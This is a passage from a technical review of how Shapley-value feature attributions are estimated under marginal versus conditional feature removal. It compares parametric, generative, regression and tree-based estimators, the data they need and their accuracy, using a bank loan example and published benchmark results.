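| Weighted average | 0.307 |
| Weighted average up to three features, then Gaussian copula | 0.236 |
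| Weighted average up to three features, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

Although the Gaussian assumption was false here, it removed two-thirds of the error that comes from using marginal removal to estimate the conditional scores. TreeSHAP, a version for tree models that supposedly accounts for some of the dependence, had an error of 1.181, no better than ignoring the dependence.

In simulations with three features, marginal removal was the least accurate choice for normal features and a linear model once the correlation exceeded 0.05. When the features formed two separate clusters, the weighted average was more accurate than both parametric methods, most clearly when the clusters were far apart. A single normal distribution puts much of its probability in the empty space between the clusters.

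Aas and colleagues also explained a mortgage-default model with 28 features and 12,696 training rows. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk of default the most according to the combined method but lowered it the most according to marginal removal. The choice of estimator therefore changes the explanation, although the true conditional scores are unknown.

### Generative models

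A more flexible approach is to train a model that fills in any missing features from any others. *Conditional inference trees* do this with one tree per coalition. Each tree repeatedly splits the training rows on a kept feature, as long as a statistical test shows an association between that feature and the removed ones. The explained input ends up in one final group, and the program draws replacements for the removed features from the rows in that group.

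This method works like the weighted average, except that the tree learns which kept features matter. The method assumes that the removed features have the same distribution throughout each group. With few rows, few associations are significant in the test, so the groups stay large, and a tree with no splits gives marginal removal.

A single neural network model can cover all coalitions. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) train a variational autoencoder with three parts. An encoder summarises a complete row as a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, a decoder turns hidden numbers back into feature values, and a second encoder produces the same kind of summary from the kept features alone. During training, they mask some features and adjust the network to reconstruct the row and bring the two summaries close together. To estimate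 $v(S)$, they pass the kept features through the second encoder, draw hidden numbers from the resulting distribution, decode them into replacement values and average the outputs of the model being explained.

The main assumption is that a few hidden numbers, between 2 and 16 in the settings that Frye and colleagues tried, capture all the dependence between features. Given those numbers, the decoder draws each feature independently. If the hidden numbers miss a link between income and debt, the replacement values will not preserve it. Several later comparisons include a similar network called VAEAC. Once trained, a generative network can be used with any model that takes the same features, because its training does not depend on $f$.

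### Regression on the kept features

Because $v(S)$ is only an average, direct regression can estimate it without drawing replacements. Among all functions of the kept features, the conditional average predicts $f(x)$ with the smallest mean squared error. The bank can therefore run its model on every past applicant and fit a regression that predicts the outputs from the kept features alone. The regression's prediction for the new applicant is the estimate of $v(S)$.

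The assumption is that the regression can represent the conditional average. For a linear model with normal features, the average is also linear, so ordinary linear regression can represent it exactly. This is no longer true if the model also includes the product $x_1x_2$, where the two features are standard normal with nonzero correlation $\rho$. If only $x_1$ is kept, the average of the product is $\rho x_1^2$, which a straight line cannot fit. If both are kept, the average is $x_1x_2$ itself, which even a sum of separate curves in $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot fit.

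Fitting a separate regression for every coalition takes a lot of computation, since 20 features would need more than a million regressions. A *surrogate* regression uses one model for all coalitions. Its input has $2d$ entries: the feature values, with removed ones set to zero, and a yes-or-no marker for each feature to distinguish a removed value from a real zero. Each training row appears once for every coalition, so 1,000 rows with 8 features become 254,000. These copies add no new information about the applicants, but the shared model can apply what it learns from one coalition to similar ones. If the model is not flexible enough, its estimates will be too similar for coalitions that should differ.

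Frye and colleagues' second estimator is a surrogate of this kind. They train a neural network to reproduce the original model's output from a random coalition of features, drawn at each training step with the probabilities in the Shapley formula.

The squared error used in training can also rank estimators on real data, where nobody knows the true $v(S)$. Averaged over new inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\hat v(S))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-v(S))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(v(S)-\hat v(S))^2\big].$$

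The cross term vanishes because $f(x)-v(S)$ averages to zero for any fixed values of the kept features. The first term on the right is variation that the kept features cannot explain, and it is the same for every estimator. Any difference between two estimators' scores therefore comes from how well they estimate $v(S)$.

Frye and colleagues compared their two estimators against a benchmark computed by exact matching. Exact matching was possible because the dataset had only ten yes-or-no features about drug use.

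| Dataset | Marginal removal | Generative network | Surrogate regression | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |

On the drug data, the generative network closed about half of the gap between marginal removal and exact matching, and the surrogate closed 97% of it. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations, but it must be retrained for each new model, even on the same features.

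### Effects of dependence and sample size

In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) tested all of these approaches except vines on the same problems. They simulated eight normally distributed features in which features $i$ and $j$ had correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$, with $\rho$ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They trained models on 1,000 rows, explained 250 further cases, and compared the scores with those computed from the known distribution.

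With independent features, marginal removal was among the best methods, as expected, and conditional inference trees were often slightly better. With dependent features, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, which is unsurprising because the data were normal. Generative models generally came next at $\rho=0.3$ and $0.5$, but the better separate regressions were more accurate than them at $\rho=0.9$. Strong dependence leaves less variation in $f(x)$ once some features are known, so the regression targets are less noisy.

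The regression results also matched the algebra. Linear regression was the best method for a linear model with dependent features, but it did poorly once the model contained products. Sums of curves did worse than other methods when the products became nonlinear. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up curves of weighted combinations of features, handled both kinds of products.

In further runs with heavy-tailed Burr-distributed features, the parametric method that assumed a Burr distribution replaced the Gaussian method as the most accurate, and VAEAC was generally second.

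Olsen and colleagues repeated the main experiments with 100 and 5,000 training rows, and some with 20,000. The ranking of methods hardly changed, except that marginal removal did relatively better with 100 rows and worse with more. Marginal removal has little to estimate, so small samples affect it less, but more rows don't remove its bias. Sums of curves and projection pursuit regression did even better with 5,000 or more rows, but the Gaussian and copula methods still beat them in most experiments.

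Errors tended to fall as the sample grew. However, the researchers also retrained the model being explained at each sample size, which changed the true scores. The results therefore do not show how many rows any method needs to reach a given accuracy. The researchers also tuned the regressions' settings but not those of the other methods, which gave the regressions some advantage.

### A prior learned from synthetic datasets

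Separate regression has usually used simple models, because training a large neural network for every coalition takes too long. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, avoids this training. Given training rows with their responses, it predicts the responses for new rows in one pass.

To estimate $v(S)$, Olsen and Christensen give TabPFN the kept columns of the training rows, with the original model's outputs as responses. The network then predicts the output for the explained input. This assumes that the regression problem resembles those in the synthetic datasets used to pretrain it. Pretraining adds no data about the bank's applicants, but it determines how the network interpolates between them.

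Their simulation with eight features and 1,000 rows used the nonlinear model with products from Olsen and colleagues' study. The data were normal, which again helped the parametric methods. TabPFN was the best regression method, both with separate coalitions and as a surrogate, and it beat the generative models at $\rho=0.5$ and $0.9$. Averaging eight passes through the network instead of using one did not meaningfully change accuracy.

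TabPFN performed worse when Olsen and Christensen gave it the complete training table and marked the removed features of the explained input as missing. On data about abalone, the squared error was at least 5, compared with about 1.1 when they handled each coalition separately. They suspect this happened because the synthetic datasets used to pretrain TabPFN contained few cases in which an entire column was missing.

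Adding training rows with the same missing values largely solved this problem, but TabPFN's standard limit of 50,000 rows allows only 197 rows per coalition with eight features and three with 14.

### Results on real data

Olsen and Christensen reused the real datasets and models from the earlier comparison. The table gives the squared error between the estimated $v(S)$ and $f(x)$, averaged over coalitions, so lower is better. For regression and TabPFN, it shows the best version on each dataset, which makes these two methods look slightly better than they are.

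| Estimator | Abalone (7 features, 3,133 rows) | Diabetes (10 features, 332 rows) | Wine (11 features, 1,349 rows) | Census income (14 features, 30,000 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Weighted average | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
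| Surrogate regression | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.045 |
| Separate regression | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN, separate coalitions | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The benefit of conditioning depends on the data. The continuous abalone features have an average correlation of 0.89, and every conditional method in the table has at most one-fifth of the squared error of marginal removal. For the diabetes patients, whose measurements are closer to normally distributed, a Gaussian model with 65 parameters and only 332 rows of data does almost as well as any other method.

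For the wine data, the model is a random forest that predicts a quality score from 0 to 10, and its output changes in steps. Separate random forests estimate its conditional averages best, with an error of 0.071, while TabPFN's best error is 0.129. Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN slightly worse on such models, which is fair for census income but understates the difference here. TabPFN improves on marginal removal by only about a fifth as much as random forests do.

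By the decomposition of the squared error, TabPFN's mean squared error in $v(S)$ must be at least $0.129-0.071=0.058$, apart from sampling noise, because the random forests' own error cannot be negative. TabPFN's typical error is therefore at least 0.24 quality points. These results support Olsen and colleagues' earlier advice to use a regression of the same type as the model being explained.

A method can require too much computation to be practical, however accurate it is. On the census data, the best separate regression took 35 days of processor time. Most of the surrogate regressions ran out of memory because the data had grown from 30,000 rows to 491 million. The best of those that finished was less accurate than marginal removal.

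*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) is an R package, with a Python version, that offers most of these estimators. It has no default, so users have to choose an estimator and with it an assumption. The package reports the squared-error criterion to help them compare estimators. The criterion ranks estimators but doesn't show how far the best one is from the truth, because the unexplained variation is unknown. It also measures errors in $v(S)$, some of which cancel in the scores. In Olsen and colleagues' simulations, however, estimators that did well on the criterion usually produced accurate scores too.

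The standard deviations that shapr reports for the scores cover only the sampling of coalitions, not the error from estimating $v(S)$ with limited data.

### Average importance is easier than a single score

Gnasso provides confidence intervals for a different quantity, and these do account for limited data. Let $V(S)=-\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-v(S;X))^2]$, where the expectation is over the whole population of inputs. The importance $\Psi_j$ is feature $j$'s Shapley value for $V$, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces the mean squared error in predicting the model's output.

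Small errors in estimating $v$ have little effect on an average of this kind. By the decomposition above, replacing $v$ with an estimate $\hat v$ changes the expected squared error by $\mathbb{E}[(\hat v-v)^2]$, so an error of 0.1 changes it by only 0.01. If the error in $\hat v$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and becomes negligible beside the sampling error of an average over $n$ rows. We can then estimate $\Psi_j$ at the usual root-$n$ rate.

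One applicant's score is a weighted sum of values of $v$ at that applicant's features, so an error of 0.1 in one of those values changes the score by 0.1 times that value's weight, without squaring. The estimate of a single score can still improve at the root-$n$ rate when it uses a Gaussian model or another model with a fixed number of parameters, but this is guaranteed only if the model is correct.

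To estimate $\Psi_j$, Gnasso splits the rows into three parts and evaluates the third with a copula fitted on the other two. For each coalition, the program draws 20 sets of replacements, computes two averages from ten draws each, and multiplies their errors. This removes the inflation that random noise would cause if the program squared the error of a single average over all 20 draws.

The theorem behind the intervals requires that the density be continuous and stay above some positive level on a bounded region, and that the estimate of $v$ converge fast enough, as just described. It also requires the feature's contribution to vary between inputs, which excludes features with no importance. In Gnasso's simulation with independent features, the intervals for the two unimportant features were still about as reliable as the rest.

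A wrong copula shifts the target itself. If $C^\star$ is the true copula and $C^\dagger$ the closest one of the assumed type, Gnasso proves that the resulting bias is at most

$$2C_0\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(C^\star\,\|\,C^\dagger)},\qquad C_0=2M_f(2M_f+L_v).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. $M_f$ is the largest absolute value of the model's output, and $L_v$ bounds how much $v$ can change for a given change in the conditional distribution.

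The bound shows that a nearly correct copula gives a small bias, but it is too loose to give a useful numerical limit. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, shifted to be centred on zero, $M_f=0.5$ and $L_v$ can be 1, so the bound is $4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The importances of all features together cannot exceed 0.25, the largest possible variance of such outputs. The bound is below 0.25 only if the KL divergence is under 0.002, which is about the divergence caused by ignoring a correlation of 0.06 between two features.

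Correlated features weaken the intervals even when the copula is correct. Gnasso's test used the model $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ with 500 rows and a correlation between the first two features.

| Correlation | Coverage for $x_1$ | Coverage for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

In a further test at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for $x_1$ fell as the data grew, from 76% with 500 rows to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual spread of the estimates fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. Gnasso attributes this to near-duplicate features, which make the conditional distribution hard to estimate, and recommends reporting one importance for the group.

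Chance variation in the sampled orders is a simpler explanation that fits the figures. Adding $x_1$ reduces the squared error by $(2+0.9)^2=8.41$ if it comes before $x_2$ and by $4(1-0.81)=0.76$ if it comes after. The true importance is the average of the two, 4.585. Gnasso sampled 30 orders, and the formula applies the same orders to every row. If each of the three parts of the data had its own 30 orders, chance variation in how often $x_1$ came first would add a spread of $7.65\times0.5/\sqrt{90}=0.40$, regardless of the number of rows.

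Combining this with the reported standard errors predicts a spread of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for the three sample sizes, close to the observed 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46. On this reading, the intervals fail because too few orders were sampled, a computing problem that extra orders would fix. Gnasso found that using more than 30 orders made no material difference, but that check used independent features and a linear model, where the order has no effect.

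Gnasso tested a wrong copula by fitting a Gaussian one to two features whose dependence was strongest at low values. Coverage fell to 80% and 88% for those features, and their estimated importances were off by about 0.1 in opposite directions. The sampled orders probably caused some of the lost coverage here too, since these two features were also strongly dependent.

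## Removing features without conditioning

Ignoring the kept values when drawing replacements avoids estimating a conditional distribution. A few thousand rows, or none at all, are then enough to compute $v(S)$ accurately. But when features are dependent, the result generally differs from the conditional average, and more data does not remove the difference.

### What each choice needs from the data

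The table lists four ways to do this, starting with the one that needs the least data. Here $r$ is the chosen baseline and $z^1,\dots,z^n$ are the reference rows.

| Removal | $v(S)$ | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ | a choice of $r$ |
| Uniform | average of $f(x_S, u_{\bar S})$, with each $u_j$ uniform on $[a_j,b_j]$ | the range of each feature |
| Product of marginals | average of $f(x_S, z_{\bar S})$, with each $z_j$ drawn separately from $p(x_j)$ | the distribution of each feature |
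| Marginal | $\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_S, z^i_{\bar S})$ | a sample of whole rows |

With a fixed baseline, the bank can enter zeros or invent a typical applicant, so it needs no records at all.

Uniform removal needs a lower and an upper limit for each feature, which are known in advance for a percentage. According to Covert and colleagues, the 2010 version of IME uses the extreme observed values as the limits for other continuous features. A single unusual row can then change every score. If one applicant earns 2 million and nobody else earns more than 200,000, nine-tenths of the replacement incomes exceed every other applicant's income. Income also has no natural upper limit, so the observed maximum can keep rising as the bank adds records, and $v(S)$ may never stabilize.

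The product of marginals can be built from features recorded separately. The bank could take incomes from a tax authority's tables and debts from a credit bureau, even if no dataset contained both for the same people. Marginal removal needs complete rows because it preserves the relationships among the removed features. Chen and colleagues suggest that marginal removal may be more common because it treats only the kept features as independent of the removed ones, whereas uniform removal and the product of marginals treat all features as independent.

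For the applicant with three yeses, the choices give these scores:

| Removal | Average output | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, all zeros | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Uniform or product of marginals | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Marginal | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Conditional, from exact matches | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For a linear model, marginal removal, the product of marginals and a fixed baseline at the feature averages all give feature $i$ the score $\beta_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\bar x_i$ its average. This holds even when the features are dependent. The bank then needs only one average per feature.

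### How many rows marginal removal needs

Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1. For a given coalition, each reference row produces one output $f(x_S,z^i_{\bar S})$, and these outputs are independent with mean $v(S)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average $\hat v(S)$ is likely to be from that mean:

$$P\big(|\hat v(S)-v(S)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

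$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is $3.69/0.005$, or about 738 rows.

That guarantee covers one coalition, but a Shapley value uses all $2^d$ of them. The probability that at least one estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/2^d$ therefore covers every coalition at once:

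$$n\ge\frac{d\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Features | Coalitions | Rows for an error of 0.05 on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,125 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3,511 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 7,670 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 14,601 |

Each added feature doubles the number of coalitions but raises the number of rows required by only 139. The same rows can be used for every coalition and every applicant. With 20 features, extending the guarantee to 1,000 applicants raises the requirement from 3,511 rows to 4,892. Halving the error always takes four times as many rows, regardless of how many features the coalition keeps.

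If every $v(S)$ is within 0.05 of its true value, the scores can still be off by 0.10. A direct bound on the scores is better. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applies Hoeffding's inequality to randomly sampled contributions with range $r$ and obtains

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)\,r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the program draws a new row with each random order of features, this covers the error from sampling both rows and orders. One feature's contribution lies between −1 and 1, so $r=2$. Estimating one score to within 0.05 then takes 2,952 draws, and estimating all 20 takes 5,348, or about 107,000 runs of the model. Doubling the number of features adds only 555 draws.

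These figures are for the worst case, in which half the outputs are 0 and half are 1. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 62 rows are enough for one coalition under the usual normal approximation. The bounds also assume that the rows are independent draws from the reference population and that the bank did not use them to train the model.

### Approximation or definition

Whether marginal removal is accurate depends on what it is supposed to estimate. As an estimate of the conditional average, its error has two parts:

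$$\hat v_{\text{marg}}-v_{\text{cond}}=(\hat v_{\text{marg}}-v_{\text{marg}})+(v_{\text{marg}}-v_{\text{cond}}).$$

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as rows are added to the bank. The second part comes from ignoring the kept values and does not change with the number of rows.

If the ten loan records reflect the true proportions in a large population, then keeping only debt gives 0.63 under marginal removal and 0.70 under conditional removal. The outputs averaged in marginal removal have a standard deviation of 0.24, so the standard error of their average is 0.075 with 10 rows, 0.024 with 100 and 0.0024 with 10,000. Adding rows makes the estimate of 0.63 more precise but doesn't change the 0.07 gap between the two methods, which is larger than the standard error from about a dozen rows onward.

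The gap is at most the range of the model's output over the removed features, multiplied by the total variation distance between their distributions with and without conditioning. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The gap is small if the features are nearly independent or the model depends little on the removed ones. In the example, the range is 0.5 and the distance is 0.3, so the limit is 0.15.

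If the bank defines "without income and job" as taking both values from a randomly chosen past applicant, then 0.63 is the correct value and there is no gap to remove. If it also defines the reference population as exactly these ten applicants, there is no sampling error either.

If the ten past applicants are instead a sample from a larger population, the bank can attach an ordinary confidence interval to a score. Each of the five with a high income gives an income score of 0 when used as a fixed baseline. Of the other five, one gives 0.5 and four give 0.4. The average is 0.21 with a standard error of 0.07, so a rough 95% interval is 0.21 ± 0.14. With 1,000 rows in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.21 ± 0.013. Conditional scores have no equally simple interval, because they are not averages over one common set of baselines.

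Lundberg and Lee introduced marginal removal as an approximation to conditional removal. Gnasso treats marginal and conditional scores as different targets, neither of which is always preferable. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, note that the marginal definition now dominates, partly because it can be interpreted causally as setting the model's inputs directly.

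The choice of target also affects how to read accuracy comparisons. In the simulation by Aas and colleagues, KernelSHAP's error of 1.182 measured its distance from the true conditional scores. It did not measure how well KernelSHAP estimated marginal scores.

### When the definitions agree

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that marginal and conditional removal coincide when the features are independent. If $z$ is a random row from the population, then

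$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})\mid z_S=x_S]=\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S].$$

The first step holds because knowing $z_S$ does not change the distribution of $z_{\bar S}$. The second replaces $x_S$ with the equal values $z_S$.

For one coalition, removing features without conditioning gives the same value as conditioning if the kept features are independent of the removed ones. This is the milder assumption that Chen and colleagues describe. But a Shapley value uses every coalition, so each feature must be independent of all the others together, which makes all the features mutually independent. For a complete set of scores, the assumption is therefore no milder than mutual independence, although a particular model may still give equal values without it. For a linear model, it is enough that the kept values do not change the averages of the removed features.

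Sundararajan and Najmi also show that using a fixed baseline is a limiting case of conditional removal, under a distribution constructed for this purpose. In this distribution, each feature independently takes the explained input's value with probability $\epsilon$ and the baseline's value otherwise. When $\epsilon$ is small, the removed features almost always have their baseline values, given the kept features.

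For the loan applicant with only debt kept and a baseline of zeros, conditional removal under this distribution gives

$$v(\{\text{debt}\})=0.4+0.3\epsilon+0.2\epsilon^2.$$

This is 0.432 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 0.403 for $\epsilon=0.01$, and it approaches the baseline value of 0.4 as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The invented population consists almost entirely of copies of the baseline, and its distribution changes with the applicant being explained. The result places fixed baselines within the same mathematical framework, but it does not make them good estimates of conditional averages in the bank's actual population.

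Marginal removal and the product of marginals can give different scores. Suppose two binary features are always equal, are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is $f=x_1x_2$. Marginal removal draws the features together, so the average output is 0.5. The product of marginals draws them separately, so both are 1 only a quarter of the time and the average is 0.25. For the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1, the scores must therefore add up to 0.5 under marginal removal and 0.75 under the product of marginals, or 0.25 and 0.375 per feature.

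Treating dependent features as independent changes even the starting point from which the scores are measured. In the loan example, the average output is 0.53 with whole rows and 0.50 with separate draws. The difference of 0.03 is the model's coefficient on the product of income and job (0.2) times their covariance (0.15). Without this product term, the two methods would agree on every coalition.

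### How stable the scores are with few rows

Analysts often use about 100 reference rows to save computing time. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (*An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, 2022) tested this practice on a neural network that predicts death in hospital from 21 variables. They took reference rows from 31,442 intensive-care admissions and explained the predictions for another 13,476. For each sample size from 100 to 1,000, they repeated the calculation with 100 different samples.

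Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the scores by a factor of 13 for the median variable, with a range of 5 to 23 across variables. Simple averaging would reduce it by a factor of 10. For five variables, the variance with 100 rows was larger than exact Shapley values of a probability could produce, probably because the scores used a different output scale or because DeepExplainer, the SHAP software's method for neural networks, only approximates Shapley values.

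Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute scores and divided each ranking into quarters. For each quarter, they compared pairs of rankings by dividing the number of variables in that quarter of both rankings by the number in that quarter of at least one.

| Quarter of the ranking | Overlap with 100 rows | Overlap with 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.90 | 0.94 |
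| Second | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Third | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Least important | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These rankings add up scores over thousands of patients. Rankings for a single person can be less stable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explained the same predictions five times with 100 reference rows each time. For a transformer trained on credit data with ten features, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 43% of comparisons. Its budget of 1,024 coalitions could cover every coalition of ten features, so this disagreement should come from the choice of rows. On two smaller datasets, about credit and diabetes, the top feature stayed the same in 96–97% of runs.

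A ranking can be unstable even when the scores are accurate. Suppose two features' scores differ by 0.002, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.04 across reference rows. With 100 rows, its standard error is 0.004. The wrong feature then comes first 31% of the time, and two runs disagree about the order 43% of the time. With 1,600 rows, the wrong feature comes first 2% of the time. An analyst who wants to name the most important feature may therefore need many more rows than one who only wants each score to within 0.05.

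### Compressing the reference rows

A bank with 20,000 records may not have time to run its model on all of them for every coalition. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) select a small subset that represents the full dataset better than a random subset does. They use kernel thinning, which looks for a subset with a low *maximum mean discrepancy* from the full dataset. To compute this discrepancy, take each function in a family of smooth functions, compare its average on the subset with its average on the full dataset, and keep the largest difference. They prove that, for smoothed versions of the subset and the full dataset, the error in $v(S)$ is at most this discrepancy multiplied by a bound on the model's output.

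Five datasets were each reduced to roughly the square root of their original number of rows. With the selected rows, KernelSHAP's average error, measured against scores from a much larger sample, was 21% to 40% lower than with a random subset of the same size. Since the error of random sampling falls as $1/\sqrt n$, random sampling would need 1.6 to 2.8 times as many rows to match this. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second.

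Compression reduces computing time but not the amount of data required, because the algorithm needs the large dataset to choose from. It also still leaves some instability in the rankings. In the credit example from Hwang and colleagues, it lowered disagreement about the top-ranked feature from 43% to 32%.

Another common shortcut, K-means, groups similar rows and uses one weighted representative for each group. Hwang and colleagues found that it gave much more consistent results across runs than random rows did. But on the credit data, its scores were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data scores. For a decision tree, the three leading features differed from the full-data ones by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows.

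The K-means representatives form a different reference distribution from the bank's actual applicants, and a tree's output can change abruptly within a group. If the bank wants scores relative to its applicants, scores computed from the representatives can therefore be inaccurate. Repeating the calculation does not reveal this error, because every run uses nearly the same representatives, so consistent results are not evidence of accuracy.

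### Confidence intervals without a fixed model

Marginal removal needs few rows because the model gives an output for any combination of features. Whitehouse and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which the function to be explained is unknown. Instead of a model, they explain the true average outcome $\mu_0(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, such as the default rate among applicants with features $x$. They construct confidence intervals for a feature's mean absolute or mean squared marginal score across the population. SHAP users commonly rank features by these averages.

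The obvious method is to fit a model, compute its scores and average them. But errors in the fitted model then bias the result, and the usual interval is valid only if they shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections. For two records $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$, they compute

$$|\phi(X)|^p+\gamma(X)\{\psi(X,X')-\phi(X)\}+\alpha(X')\{Y'-\mu(X')\},$$

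with $p=1$ for the mean absolute score and $p=2$ for the mean square. Here $\phi$ is the estimated score, $\psi$ is the score with $X'$ as a fixed baseline, and $\mu$ is the fitted model. The second term corrects errors in $\phi$, and the third uses actual outcomes to correct errors in $\mu$. The weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, also estimated from data, make small errors cancel to first order. The final estimate averages this expression over all pairs of records.

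For the mean square, the error in $\phi$ must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and the other estimates must meet some conditions. The mean absolute score is harder because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where many people's scores may lie. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with the smooth function $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$ and increase $\beta$ with the sample size. If the scores have a bounded density near zero, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$, so the error in $\phi$ must shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$. By the classical rate for a general function of 20 features, $\phi$ must then have more than 30 derivatives, compared with more than ten for the mean square.

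Dependence between features also matters again. The weight $\alpha$ involves conditional averages given the kept features, for every coalition. It also contains the ratio

$$\omega_S(x)=\frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x)},$$

which compares how often marginal removal produces a combination with how often it occurs in the population. The theory requires that this ratio not be too variable, and it generally fails if marginal removal creates combinations that never occur. A fitted model still gives an output for such combinations, whether or not that output is meaningful, but no amount of data can reveal their true average outcome.

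If a feature has no effect, its scores are zero for everyone, so their variance is zero and the normal approximation no longer holds. Whitehouse and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

### What tree software assumes

For decision trees and tree ensembles, the removal method can depend on whether the user supplies reference rows. Since version 0.47, the tree explainer in the SHAP package has used a setting called "auto", which applies marginal removal (called "interventional" in the package) if there are reference rows and a "path-dependent" method otherwise. Gnasso's description of marginal removal as the default in recent releases is therefore true only when the user provides reference data. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the same condition for an earlier version.

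The marginal variant takes time proportional to the number of reference rows, and SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. shapiq, another Python package for Shapley values, uses the path-dependent method by default and offers marginal removal as an option. Two analysts using standard settings can therefore get different scores for the same tree model.

The path-dependent method needs no separate reference rows because the model stores how many training rows followed each branch. The algorithm follows the explained input's branch when the tree splits on a kept feature, and follows both branches, weighted by those counts, when it splits on a removed feature. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation to conditional removal.

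How good the approximation is depends on the arrangement of the tree. Suppose the bank writes its loan formula as a tree that splits on income first, then job, then debt, with branch counts from the ten past applicants. To find $v(S)$ with only debt kept, the algorithm averages over income and job before it reaches debt. Half of the past applicants have a high income, and four-fifths of those have a long job, so

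$$v(\{\text{debt}\})=0.5\,(0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.7)+0.5\times0.4=0.63.$$

This equals the marginal value. If the tree instead splits on debt first, then income, then job, the algorithm goes straight to the five past applicants with low debt. Three of them have a high income, and all three have a long job, so

$$v(\{\text{debt}\})=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.4=0.70,$$

which is the conditional value. Both trees compute the same function from the same records, yet the order of their splits changes $v(S)$. In an email to Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg described the assumption behind this method as features that follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

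## What an attribution means under each choice

For the loan applicant with only debt kept, marginal removal gives 0.63 and conditional removal gives 0.70. Researchers disagree about which version is standard. In February 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues described marginal removal as dominant, while Olsen and Christensen wrote that conditional removal had become standard. Anyone reading a published score needs to know whether it was computed with marginal or conditional removal.

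### Two correlated features

A linear model with two features is enough to show the difference. Suppose a bank scores applicants with

$$f=b_1x_1+b_2x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings. Both are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is $r$. The average output is zero, so the two scores add up to $f$.

Under marginal removal, a removed feature averages zero regardless of the other feature's value. Under conditional removal, the remaining feature also predicts the removed one. An applicant with income $x_1$ has expected savings of $rx_1$, and one with savings $x_2$ has an expected income of $rx_2$.

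| Features kept | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $0$ |
| income | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1+rb_2x_1$ |
| savings | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2+rb_1x_2$ |
| both | $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ |

In the marginal column, income adds $b_1x_1$ whether it arrives first or second, so that is its score. In the conditional column, the average over the two orders is

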